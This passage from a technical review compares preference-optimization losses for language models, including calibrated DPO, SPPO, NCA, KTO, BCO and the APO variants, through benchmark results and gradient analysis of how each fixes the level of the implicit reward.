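For their main test, Xiao and colleagues trained the Zephyr model on UltraFeedback after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The version they used has 64,000 prompts with four responses each. The response that GPT-4 scored highest on average is the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one. Three of the seven benchmarks appear below. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, MATH has competition problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those on formatting.

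| Method | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before preference training | 28.13 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 10.49 | 1.36 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 11.52 | 1.25 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 12.45 | 1.38 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 13.32 | 2.15 |
| Calibrated DPO | 34.87 | 21.72 | 2.42 |

On the other four benchmarks, calibrated DPO beat DPO by 0.3 to 2.0 points. On IFEval, it scored more than eight points above the next best method. Its 13-point gain over DPO on GSM8K partly reflects that DPO had made the model worse than it was before training. SLiC, which uses a hinge loss on the gap and does not fix a level, came within 1.1 points of calibrated DPO. With 1,319 test problems, sampling error alone is about 1.3 points. The MATH scores correspond to roughly 121 and 68 correct answers out of 5,000. The paper does not report variation between training runs.

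The comparison with IPO comes closest to testing the level term. If the preference term is negligible, calibrated DPO without ½(u + v)² is IPO with half the β. Calibrated DPO scores 7.7 points higher than IPO on GSM8K and 10.2 points higher on IFEval. This would be strong evidence for fixing the level if the methods otherwise matched, but they may not. The paper lists the β values searched for calibrated DPO but not for IPO, and an equivalent IPO run would need a β as low as 0.0005.

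For summarization and dialogue, Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's outputs with those of the SFT model and with the chosen responses in the data. The numbers are win rates in percent.

| Method | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against chosen | Dialogue, against SFT | Dialogue, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22 | 57.58 | 69.32 | 59.35 |
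| IPO | 72.17 | 56.51 | 63.19 | 55.12 |
| CPO | 73.13 | 58.89 | 72.30 | 63.39 |
| Calibrated DPO | 75.61 | 59.37 | 73.52 | 64.61 |

Calibrated DPO leads DPO by 1.8 to 5.3 points. It leads CPO, which trains without a reference model and adds a likelihood term for the chosen response, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Some of the published examples also raise doubts about the DPO baseline. In one summary, the DPO model repeats the word "cough" until the output ends, and in several dialogues it keeps repeating itself. GPT-4 preferred calibrated DPO in these examples, so they may not be typical, but such repetition often means that training has damaged a model.

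In the remaining experiment, GPT-2 Large had to continue IMDb movie reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the true reward. Calibrated DPO reached a reward of 0.645, compared with 0.617 for DPO and 0.626 for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Its text was also more fluent as measured by GPT-2, with a lower perplexity than DPO's (32.31 against 34.21). Xiao and colleagues also added the calibration term to IPO and SLiC, and both methods performed better on the dialogue data.

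The reward curves are the most direct evidence that the anchor affects the level of the implicit rewards. On UltraFeedback and TL;DR, calibrated DPO steadily raised the probability of chosen responses above the reference, whereas under DPO it fell below. The probability of rejected responses fell under both methods. Smaller values of β generally gave better results, which is consistent with the loss working more by separating the responses than by moving them to their targets.

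### Win rates as targets

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) arrives at the same pair of squares from game theory. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a game in which two language models each try to write the response that a judge prefers. In round t, the current policy π_t writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. The loss for one response is

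[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) − η(P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)]²

Here η corresponds to 1/β, and the reference model is the policy from the start of the round. A response should become more probable if it beats the current policy more than half the time, and less probable if it wins less than half the time. If there are only two responses and one always beats the other, the win rates are 1 and 0 and the targets are +η/2 and −η/2. After scaling, these targets give exactly the squared terms of calibrated DPO, so its ±1/2 can be read as a win rate minus one half.

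The one half in SPPO's targets replaces the partition function term, β log Z. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) keeps log Z in the pairwise version of the loss, which makes the implicit-reward targets 1 − β log Z for the chosen response and −β log Z for the rejected one. Setting β log Z to 1/2 gives ±1/2. SPPO therefore replaces the soft maximum of the rewards, β log Z, with their mean, which is 1/2 because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half.

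SPPO raises the probability of every response with a win rate above 0.5, but this threshold is too low whenever some responses are better than others. With a perfectly consistent judge, a response's win rate equals its quantile. At the η of 1,000 that Wu and colleagues used, only responses with a win rate above 0.993 should then gain probability. Wu and colleagues justify the constant that sets the threshold by assuming that each comparison is equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, however, every response would win half its comparisons in the long run, so there would be no preferences to learn.

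Their other argument is better. When responses come from the current policy, adding the same constant to every target does not change the average direction of the first update, because raising the log-probability of every response, weighted by how often the model writes it, has no net effect. The constant only adds noise. This argument holds less well as the policy moves during a round, and because SPPO trains on only the best and worst of five samples. It does not apply to calibrated DPO on UltraFeedback, where the responses come from other models.

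Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, each with about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, judged the responses. They also trained the model with DPO and IPO, using the same procedure. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by GSM8K accuracy.

| Round | SPPO | DPO | IPO | SPPO, GSM8K | DPO, GSM8K | IPO, GSM8K |
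|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.11 | 17.11 | 17.11 | 41.93 | 41.93 | 41.93 |
| 1 | 24.79 | 23.81 | 23.78 | 43.82 | 40.33 | 43.75 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 24.23 | 21.08 | 44.35 | 39.95 | 39.20 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 22.30 | 20.06 | 42.68 | 32.30 | 37.45 |

After one round, the three methods are within about a point of each other on AlpacaEval. In later rounds, SPPO keeps improving while the methods that control only the gap decline, especially in math. A separately released model trained with three rounds of DPO scored 26.39, better than this DPO run, so part of SPPO's lead depends on which DPO model it is compared with.

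SPPO also had more information, since it estimated each win rate from five responses. When Wu and colleagues used only the best and worst responses to estimate win rates, the final length-controlled score barely moved, from 28.53 to 28.26, although the ordinary win rate fell from 31.02 to 28.22. The change also cut the largest possible target from 400 nats to 250, because each response counts as a tie with itself in the average. The exact size of a target seems to matter little when it is this far away.

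Because the reference moves, the model can drift away from the original. *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty for this drift, on the grounds that a small preference model such as PairRM may misjudge responses unlike those it was trained on. *S-SPPO* (2026) instead scales the targets by how similar in meaning the two responses are. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), a method for image generators, also uses win rates as rewards. It computes them against the pretrained model but fits only the difference between two responses, so it does not set an absolute level for either one.

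### Independent tests

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 preference losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with five training runs per loss on pairs the model had generated from GSM8K problems. Calibrated DPO averaged 52.2% on GSM8K and SPPO 52.6%, against 49.8% for DPO. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. IPO scored 52.4% without constraining the level, so the level term seems to have added nothing on this task.

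With five runs per method, the test could easily have missed a real benefit, since even another method's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant. The spread between runs is also hard to interpret, because a software bug gave runs with different random seeds the same data order, and 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs.

Li also calls calibrated DPO's training pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45, but this may be a misreading. At the study's usual β of 0.1, the published formula gives a loss of about 50.7 before the first update, almost all of it from the two squared terms. If Li's code follows the formula, a final loss of 10 to 45 means that the log-ratios moved toward their targets. SPPO's loss of 84 is harder to explain.

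*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) tests a related correction, also called reward calibration, which aims to lower the rejected response without also lowering the chosen one. Adding it to DPO raised the average benchmark score by 12.2 points in one setting and 0.5 in another. The larger gain includes a rise from 22.7% to 60.9% on ARC, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, so DPO without the correction did no better than guessing. Where the original method already worked well, the correction changed the average by 0.15 points or less.

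## How do other losses fix a zero point for the implicit reward?

Calibrated DPO gives every response a numerical target. A loss can instead compare each implicit reward with a zero point, a value that chosen responses should exceed and rejected ones should fall below. With a fixed zero point, the loss changes when both responses in a pair lose probability, because their rewards shift relative to it, but if the zero point moves with the rewards, both can lose probability as freely as under DPO.

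### Noise contrastive alignment

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) trains the model to guess where a single response came from. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the response comes from the optimal policy π\* or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from π\* is

π\*(y|x) / (π\*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)) = σ(log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

NCA uses the implicit reward r̂ to represent log(π\*/π_ref) and trains it as a classifier. An implicit reward of zero then means that the response is equally probable under π\* and π_ref. The average of exp(r̂) over the reference model's responses must be one, which removes the arbitrary function C(x) that DPO leaves undetermined.

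Nobody can sample from π\* before training, so Chen and colleagues take the responses in the dataset and weight them by their rewards. When the data contains only a pair, the chosen response gets all the weight. Writing r̂_w and r̂_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

L_NCA = −log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l)

The first term raises the chosen response and the other two lower both responses. The derivatives are

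∂L/∂r̂_w = (3/2) σ(r̂_w) − 1

∂L/∂r̂_l = ½ σ(r̂_l)

NCA's derivative with respect to the chosen reward is zero when σ(r̂_w) = 2/3, which puts that reward at ln 2, or about 0.69. The derivative with respect to the rejected reward is always positive, so training keeps pushing that reward down, although the gradient shrinks as the reward falls. Before the first update, the two derivatives are −1/4 and +1/4, so NCA's gradient starts in the same direction as DPO's with half the magnitude.

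At β = 0.1, a reward of ln 2 is a log-ratio of 6.9 nats, which makes the chosen response 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as under the reference model. At β = 0.01, the same reward is a log-ratio of 69 nats, or a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which some short answers cannot reach.

At the minimum, the pair satisfies the averaging condition, since exp(ln 2) = 2, exp(r̂_l) approaches 0, and their average is 1. NCA in effect treats the two responses as everything the reference model could write, half of it good and half bad. If π\* keeps only the good half, its probability doubles. With K responses and one clear winner, the same calculation gives the winner an implicit reward of ln K. The zero point therefore depends on estimating the partition function from two to four responses, and in UltraFeedback those responses come from other models.

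Doubling corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.69, however, and NCA reaches that figure only at β = 1. The derivation equates the implicit reward with the log-ratio, while the training code multiplies the log-ratio by β. At β = 0.1, a reward of 0.69 therefore requires a log-ratio of 6.9, which makes the chosen response 1,024 times more probable. No policy could achieve this if the pair were the reference model's whole output. For β below one, a valid policy must satisfy the averaging condition on exp(r̂/β) instead of exp(r̂), and NCA's theoretical optimum violates that condition whenever the rewards differ. Its reward levels are too high, like those of calibrated DPO. At 6.9 nats the error is harmless for most long responses, because their probabilities have plenty of room to rise.

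### What NCA gained

The likelihood curves that Chen and colleagues plot match the theory. The probability of the chosen responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO.

The chat experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, with all four responses per prompt and their GPT-4 scores. They also tested InfoNCA, a related method that identifies the best response among several. InfoNCA compares responses only with each other, so it does not fix the absolute level of the implicit reward. With a single pair, it reduces to DPO. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten.

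| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, on pairs | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA is the fair comparison for NCA because both used the same data. InfoNCA scored higher on both automatic benchmarks, but human judges slightly favored NCA, so fixing the absolute level of the implicit reward did little for chat performance.

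The results for math and coding look very different. For these, Chen and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired reasoning attempts, with β = 0.1 throughout. The table shows four of the eight benchmarks included in the average. SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval and LeetCode test programming.

| Model | Average | MATH | SVAMP | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
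| 7B before preference training | 24.5 | 5.8 | 26.9 | 3.3 | 28.1 |
| 7B with DPO | 25.5 | 6.4 | 34.1 | 2.2 | 31.7 |
| 7B with NCA | 35.7 | 11.7 | 65.3 | 3.3 | 26.8 |
| 8×7B before preference training | 56.3 | 40.1 | 85.9 | 16.7 | 61.0 |
| 8×7B with DPO | 50.1 | 35.3 | 67.3 | 17.2 | 47.6 |
| 8×7B with NCA | 57.9 | 41.6 | 86.8 | 21.1 | 62.8 |

Nearly all of NCA's ten-point lead at 7B comes from three sets of word problems, and its HumanEval score is lower than DPO's. With the larger model, most of NCA's lead comes from DPO's decline, since DPO lost 6.2 points from the starting point while NCA gained only 1.6. The researchers used the same β for both losses, so a better-tuned DPO run might have lost less.

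Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for reasoning, where the chosen response is often a correct solution worth imitating. They think DPO may work better for general instruction-following, because the chosen response there is only the better of two. They also found NCA less sensitive to its settings than DPO, which collapsed in some runs.

### KTO and the average response

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. To train on preference pairs, they split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example. With equal weights, the loss for the pair is

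L_KTO = [1 − σ(r̂_w − z)] + [1 − σ(z − r̂_l)], where z = β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The paper calls the log-ratio the reward and multiplies it by β afterwards. Holding z at 0 turns this into APO-zero, one of the anchored objectives of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues.

By the definition of the KL divergence, z is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. At the RLHF optimum, a response's implicit reward exceeds z exactly when its reward exceeds the optimal policy's average reward. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C at β = 1, z would be 0.32, so C (0.97) is above z and B (−0.03) is below it. Exceeding z is a stricter test than gaining probability, because a response with an implicit reward between 0 and z has gained probability but is worse than average.

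Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z by matching each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same small batch, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. They don't backpropagate through z, and they acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They say z can be set to 0 if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable responses.

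KTO constrains the level of the implicit reward, but it constrains a fall more firmly than a rise because its zero point, z, can't go below zero. If training makes all kinds of responses more probable regardless of the prompt, z rises too, and the chosen response gains nothing relative to it. If training makes them all less probable, z stays at zero and the chosen response's reward falls below it.

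KTO's gradient is weak, though, for a chosen response whose reward has fallen far below the zero point. The derivative of its loss with respect to r̂_w has size σ(r̂_w − z) · σ(z − r̂_w), which is 1/4 at the zero point and shrinks on both sides. The chosen responses in Sasaki and Sato's long DPO run lost 61 nats of log-probability, which is a reward of −6.1 at β = 0.1. At that reward and with z = 0, KTO's derivative is about 110 times smaller than at the start of training, while NCA's is four times larger. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO because a desirable response with a very low reward may be mislabelled, but they acknowledge that KTO may also ignore examples that are merely hard to learn.

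They also warn that too high a learning rate makes the rewards of both desirable and undesirable examples decline, so a zero point in the loss does not guarantee that the chosen response's reward stays above it.

Their ablations on UltraFeedback separate the zero point from the shape of the loss. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
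| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without z | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

Removing z, the moving zero point, lowers KTO's scores by about four points on each of two benchmarks. On two others, it changes the score by 0.2 points or less. Replacing σ with log σ keeps z, but the gradient no longer fades at very low rewards, and scores on the first two benchmarks fall by 11.0 and 9.4 points. Most of KTO's lead over DPO therefore seems to come from the fading gradient rather than the moving zero point.

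### Binary Classifier Optimization and its running average

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) also trains on single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from ordinary binary cross-entropy, with the implicit reward as the classifier's score:

−log σ(r̂_w) − log σ(−r̂_l)

They prove that this is always larger than the DPO loss for the same pair, so driving it down drives the DPO loss down too. In this form the zero point is fixed at 0. The bound also holds if a constant δ is subtracted from both rewards, and Jung and colleagues choose δ to bring the two losses closer together:

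L_BCO = −log σ(r̂_w − δ) − log σ(δ − r̂_l), where δ = ½ (average chosen reward + average rejected reward)

In practice, δ is a moving average over training. BCO also reweights the thumbs-down examples so that their prompts resemble those of the thumbs-up examples. The two sets can differ if, for example, a model writes well but codes badly, since most of its thumbs-up responses would be to writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down responses to coding prompts.

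Does a zero point of this kind fix the level? If every implicit reward falls by 3, δ eventually falls by 3 as well, and the loss returns to its old value. With δ exactly halfway between the two rewards of a pair, the loss becomes −2 log σ(margin/2), which depends on the margin alone. The three models that DPO could not tell apart at β = 0.1 show the difference:

| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | NCA loss | KTO loss with z = 0 | BCO loss with δ at the midpoint |
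|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| +3 | +1 | 2.23 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| −2 | −4 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

In KTO, the second model would also reach 0.54 if z rose to 2. The third would reach it only at z = −3, which the cutoff does not allow.

BCO still constrains the rewards in two ways. First, it uses a single δ for all prompts, so a pair whose rewards fall well below the average gets a strong upward push on its chosen response. This leaves one free constant for the whole dataset, rather than one per prompt as in DPO. Second, δ is a moving average that lags behind the rewards, which slows a general fall. For example, with a margin of 2 and a δ that lags 0.1 above the midpoint between the two rewards, the upward weight on the chosen response is 0.289 and the downward weight on the rejected one is 0.250. Once the fall stops, δ catches up and nothing brings the rewards back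 to their earlier level.

The moving zero point gave better results in experiments. On Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback, with models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, adding the shift improved on plain cross-entropy in all four combinations of dataset and model size and beat DPO in two. In a separate test with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the shift raised the small model's win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12.18% to 13.75%, and the full method reached 16.16%. Jung and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, and they describe the gain from the shift alone as slight.

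A fixed zero may have done worse in the paired runs because the reference models had already been fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that such a reference model is hard to improve on. Plain cross-entropy pushes the chosen responses above their reference probability without limit.

### Learning the zero point

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, train the zero point together with the policy. Their method, UAPO, has the same form as BCO, with a utility anchor u(x) in the place of δ:

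L_UAPO = −log σ(r̂_w − u(x)) − log σ(u(x) − r̂_l)

UAPO's anchor is the score of a dummy token plus a constant γ. In the theoretical analysis, it is a trainable linear function that compares the policy with the reference model on the prompt. The two models are identical before training, so the anchor starts at γ. UAPO compares each response with the anchor separately, so it can use unpaired data, such as one good response and three bad ones.

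For any given pair, the anchor that minimizes UAPO's loss is the midpoint of the two rewards. If the anchor is flexible enough to reach it, the loss again becomes −2 log σ(margin/2), now separately for each prompt. UAPO could then absorb even the prompt-specific shifts that BCO resists. The paper presents the anchor as a way to handle uncertain labels, which doesn't require a fixed level. Both the anchor and KTO's z move, although Wang and colleagues contrast the anchor with KTO's "fixed middle state". UAPO trains its anchor with gradients, while KTO only estimates z.

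### Is a zero point necessary?

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that reward-based methods need an outside convention to fix the constant, and that the choice matters when data is limited. They say a large constant keeps the model's responses close to those in the data, while a small one makes unfamiliar responses more likely.

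One convention, used by reinforcement learning methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sets zero at the average reward of the responses sampled for a prompt by subtracting that average from each reward. Another, from work on hallucination, gives the answer "I don't know" a reward of zero, correct answers a positive reward, and incorrect answers a negative one.

Giving "I don't know" a reward of zero fixes the zero point of the reward, but the answer's probability can still change. Its optimal log-ratio is −log Z(x). Suppose correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, β is 1, and the reference model outputs "I don't know" 10% of the time. If the reference model is right 60% of the time and wrong 30%, the optimal policy outputs "I don't know" 5.4% of the time. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and wrong 70%, this rises to 11.1%. These changes are sensible, but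 a loss that held the answer's implicit reward at zero would prevent them by keeping its probability at 10%.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), scores a response by its regret, the gap between the best value attainable from a given point and the value of what the response's author went on to do. A constant added to every reward raises both values equally and cancels. With β as the coefficient,

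regret = −β [log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − D]

where D measures how far the model that wrote the response departs from the optimal policy in the rest of the text. RePO puts the policy being trained in the place of π\* and applies the DPO loss to the difference between two regrets.

RePO solves a different problem from NCA. Regret has a natural zero, and RePO needs no anchor to define its preferences. But its loss uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so both scores can still fall together, and the loss doesn't determine whether the chosen response becomes more probable.

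The results don't settle whether an anchor helps. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, RePO scored 27.1% and 60.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. KTO scored 30.4% and 63.9%, and DPO 23.4% and 44.5%. On MATH, RePO and KTO scored 54.5% and 54.4% with the smaller model, and KTO led by 1.8 points with the larger one. In the math runs, Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO and gave KTO a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what its developers recommend. KTO and RePO also differ in many ways besides their zero points.

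The comparison tables in the UAPO and RePO papers reverse the sign of the rejected term in the KTO loss. Minimizing the loss as printed would raise the implicit reward of the rejected response.

### "Anchored" methods that leave the level free

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025), short for Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, uses "anchored" to mean subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO already does, rather than fixing the level of the implicit reward. The method divides these log-ratios by a temperature τ and applies a softmax across a group of responses. Adding a constant to every log-ratio in the group leaves the softmax output unchanged. Wang presents this shift invariance as a strength because it cancels the baseline biases of different annotators.

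For two responses with a definite winner, the ADPO loss is −log σ((u − v)/τ), where u and v are the chosen and rejected log-ratios. This is the standard DPO loss with β = 1/τ. The paper describes ordinary DPO as the case with a uniform reference model, which makes its anchored version look newer than it is. Soft labels, which give the probability that a response wins, make the optimal gap between u and v finite but still leave their absolute level unconstrained.

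The last column below gives the effect of adding the same amount to every implicit reward.

| Method | Zero point | Does it move during training? | Does a common shift change the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 0 | No | Yes |
| Cross-entropy without a shift | 0 | No | Yes |
| KTO | β times the estimated KL divergence, never below 0 | Yes, with each small batch | Yes, but z can absorb upward shifts |
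| BCO | Midpoint of the average chosen and rejected rewards | Yes, as a moving average | Only until δ catches up |
| UAPO | A learned value for each prompt | Yes, through training | Only until the anchor catches up |
| RePO | None | – | No |
| ADPO | None | – | No |

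## How do the anchored objectives make the chosen response rise or fall?

Anchored preference optimization (APO) measures rewards from a fixed zero, as NCA does, but comes in versions that push the chosen response in opposite directions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues intend APO-zero for data whose chosen responses are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down for data whose chosen responses are worse. The losses for one pair are

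L_zero = −σ(r̂_w) + σ(r̂_l)

L_down = σ(r̂_w) − σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

Both losses use σ itself, whereas DPO uses log σ. The slope of σ is δ(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which also sets the size of KTO's gradient. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.197 at ±1, 0.105 at ±2 and about 0.007 at ±5.

### APO-zero

The derivatives of the first loss are

∂L_zero/∂r̂_w = −δ(r̂_w)

∂L_zero/∂r̂_l = +δ(r̂_l)

Training moves against the derivative, so APO-zero always pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The size of each push depends only on that response's own reward, whereas DPO gives both responses the same weight, σ(−margin).

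The loss falls toward −1 as the chosen reward rises and the rejected reward falls, so no finite pair of rewards minimizes it. For a given margin, however, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal and opposite. With a margin of 2, it is −0.46 when the chosen and rejected rewards are (+1, −1), −0.22 at (+3, +1) and −0.10 at (−2, −4). If both rewards have drifted below zero, the loss pushes the chosen response up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down, which moves the pair back toward zero.

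This correction weakens as the chosen reward moves away from its starting value. At a chosen reward of −5, the upward push is about 38 times weaker than at the start, while calibrated DPO's squared penalty at β = 0.1 pulls eleven times harder than at the start. APO-zero can therefore counter a small fall but barely acts on a large one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present this weakening as an advantage, citing the KTO paper's argument that it makes training more robust.

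The coefficient β determines how far the log-probability must fall before the push fades. A reward of −5 corresponds to a drop of 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 nats at β = 0.01.

### APO-down

The second loss has one term for the chosen response and one for the margin:

∂L_down/∂r̂_w = δ(r̂_w) − δ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

∂L_down/∂r̂_l = δ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

Before the first update, both rewards are zero, and the two parts of the chosen response's derivative cancel (0.25 − 0.25 = 0). The rejected response has a derivative of 0.25, so at first the loss pushes down only that response. This opens the margin, and δ(r̂_w − r̂_l) falls below 0.25. The two parts then no longer cancel, and the loss starts to push the chosen response down too.

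The downward push lasts as long as the chosen reward is closer to zero than the margin is. When both rewards are negative, this means that the rejected reward must be more than twice as negative as the chosen one. Two cases with a chosen reward of −1 show the difference:

- At (−1, −3), the margin is 2. The chosen response's derivative is 0.197 − 0.105 = +0.092, so the loss pushes it further down.
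- At (−1, −1.5), the margin is 0.5. The derivative is 0.197 − 0.235 = −0.038, so the loss pushes the chosen response back up.

If the chosen and rejected rewards could move independently, training that starts with both at zero would never reach the second case, because the rejected reward would always stay more than twice as negative as the chosen one. In a real model, the two responses share parameters, so training can still reach that case.

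APO-down does not always lower the chosen response. At (+3, +1), the derivative is 0.045 − 0.105 = −0.060, so the loss raises the chosen response even though its reward is already high. This happens whenever both rewards are positive and the chosen one is higher. The margin can also narrow for a while. At (−1, −4), the loss pushes the chosen response down with a strength of 0.151 and the rejected one with only 0.045. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that APO-down lowers the rejected response even more than the chosen one, which fits the overall course of training but not every step.

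APO-down has no finite minimum either. Its loss approaches −1 as the chosen reward falls without limit and the margin grows without limit.

The table compares the pushes at the start of training and for the three models that DPO does not distinguish. A plus sign means the loss pushes the response up. Values are shown before multiplication by β.

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO (chosen, rejected) | APO-zero (chosen, rejected) | APO-down (chosen, rejected) |
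|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +0.500, −0.500 | +0.250, −0.250 | 0, −0.250 |
| +1, −1 | +0.119, −0.119 | +0.197, −0.197 | −0.092, −0.105 |
| +3, +1 | +0.119, −0.119 | +0.045, −0.197 | +0.060, −0.105 |
| −2, −4 | +0.119, −0.119 | +0.105, −0.018 | 0, −0.105 |

### From the push to the probability

The derivatives treat the two rewards as free numbers, but shared parameters tie them together. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. For a small step of plain gradient descent on APO-zero, the change in the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to

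δ(r̂_w) · ‖g_w‖² − δ(r̂_l) · (g_w · g_l)

The first term is the direct push on the chosen response. The second is the spillover from lowering the rejected response, and it depends on the overlap g_w · g_l, which is positive when raising the probability of one response would also raise the other's. If the overlap is positive and the spillover is larger than the direct push, the chosen response loses probability even though the first term raises it.

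APO-zero cannot prevent the chosen response from falling at the first step. Both pushes are 0.25, so the update has the same direction as DPO's and half its size. If the overlap is 1.5 times ‖g_w‖², the chosen response falls under both losses. Suppose the overlap is still the same when the rewards reach (−2, −4). The change under DPO is then proportional to 0.119 × (1 − 1.5), or about −0.06, so the chosen response keeps falling. Under APO-zero, the change is proportional to 0.105 − 0.018 × 1.5, or about +0.08, so the chosen response starts to recover. The results differ because APO-zero's push on the rejected response has almost disappeared, since that response's reward has fallen further.

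APO-down can lower the chosen response from the first step through spillover alone. The direct push on it is zero, but lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one if the overlap is positive.

When both responses open with the same text, its probability enters both rewards in the same way. Under DPO, the upward and downward pushes on that text always cancel. Under APO-zero, they cancel only when the two rewards are equally far from zero. For example, a chosen reward of −2 and a rejected reward of −4 leave a net upward push of 0.087. Under APO-down, the net push is always downward, with size δ(r̂_w), which is 0.25 at the first step.

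*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses APO-zero instead of DPO for preference pairs that often differ by a single noun phrase. The paper identifies such small differences as a known cause of likelihood displacement.

### What happened to the rewards in training

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 epochs with β = 0.1 on four datasets of about 30,000 pairs each. In one, both responses came from the model, and in another, both came from other models. In the remaining two, GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen response by revising the model's answer or writing a new one. For each dataset, they tracked the rewards on 100 pairs held out from training.

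On every dataset, APO-zero gave the highest rewards for both chosen and rejected responses, APO-down gave the lowest, and DPO fell in between. DPO followed APO-zero in the first steps and then moved toward APO-down for the rest of training.

The derivatives suggest why. DPO and APO-zero start with updates in the same direction, so their early curves should be similar. As the rejected reward falls, APO-zero pushes it down less, while DPO keeps pushing both responses with equal weight, so the spillover continues. APO-zero's weakening push would also explain why even the rejected responses kept higher rewards under it.

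The chosen response can have the higher reward and still be less probable than the rejected one, because the anchor at zero refers to each response's own starting probability, and these can be very different. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, for example, started out much less probable under Llama than Llama's own answers. After training, the revisions had the higher rewards, but the original answers were still more probable.

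In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured how much different losses change the log-probability of chosen and rejected responses in speech models, which generate sequences of sound tokens. The chosen responses were expert speech, and the rejected ones were the model's own output from before training. In their first experiment, they trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter model, on human recordings. The table shows the average change, in nats per token, on fixed sets of expert speech and of the model's initial output.

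| β | Loss | Expert speech | Model's initial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | DPO | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| 0.1 | APO-zero | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| 0.1 | NCA | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| 0.01 | DPO | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| 0.01 | APO-zero | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| 0.01 | NCA | +0.061 | −7.078 |

At β = 0.1, APO-zero raised the probability of 99.8% of the expert sequences, and DPO raised none. Vu and colleagues also tried a second speech model, synthetic expert speech, and a two-stage procedure that begins with partly expert sequences. In all eight combinations at β = 0.1, APO-zero raised the average log-probability of expert speech, while DPO lowered it in seven. This is good evidence that the anchor controls the direction of change in practice, although Vu and colleagues caution that the incentives in a loss do not guarantee any particular change in a model with shared parameters.

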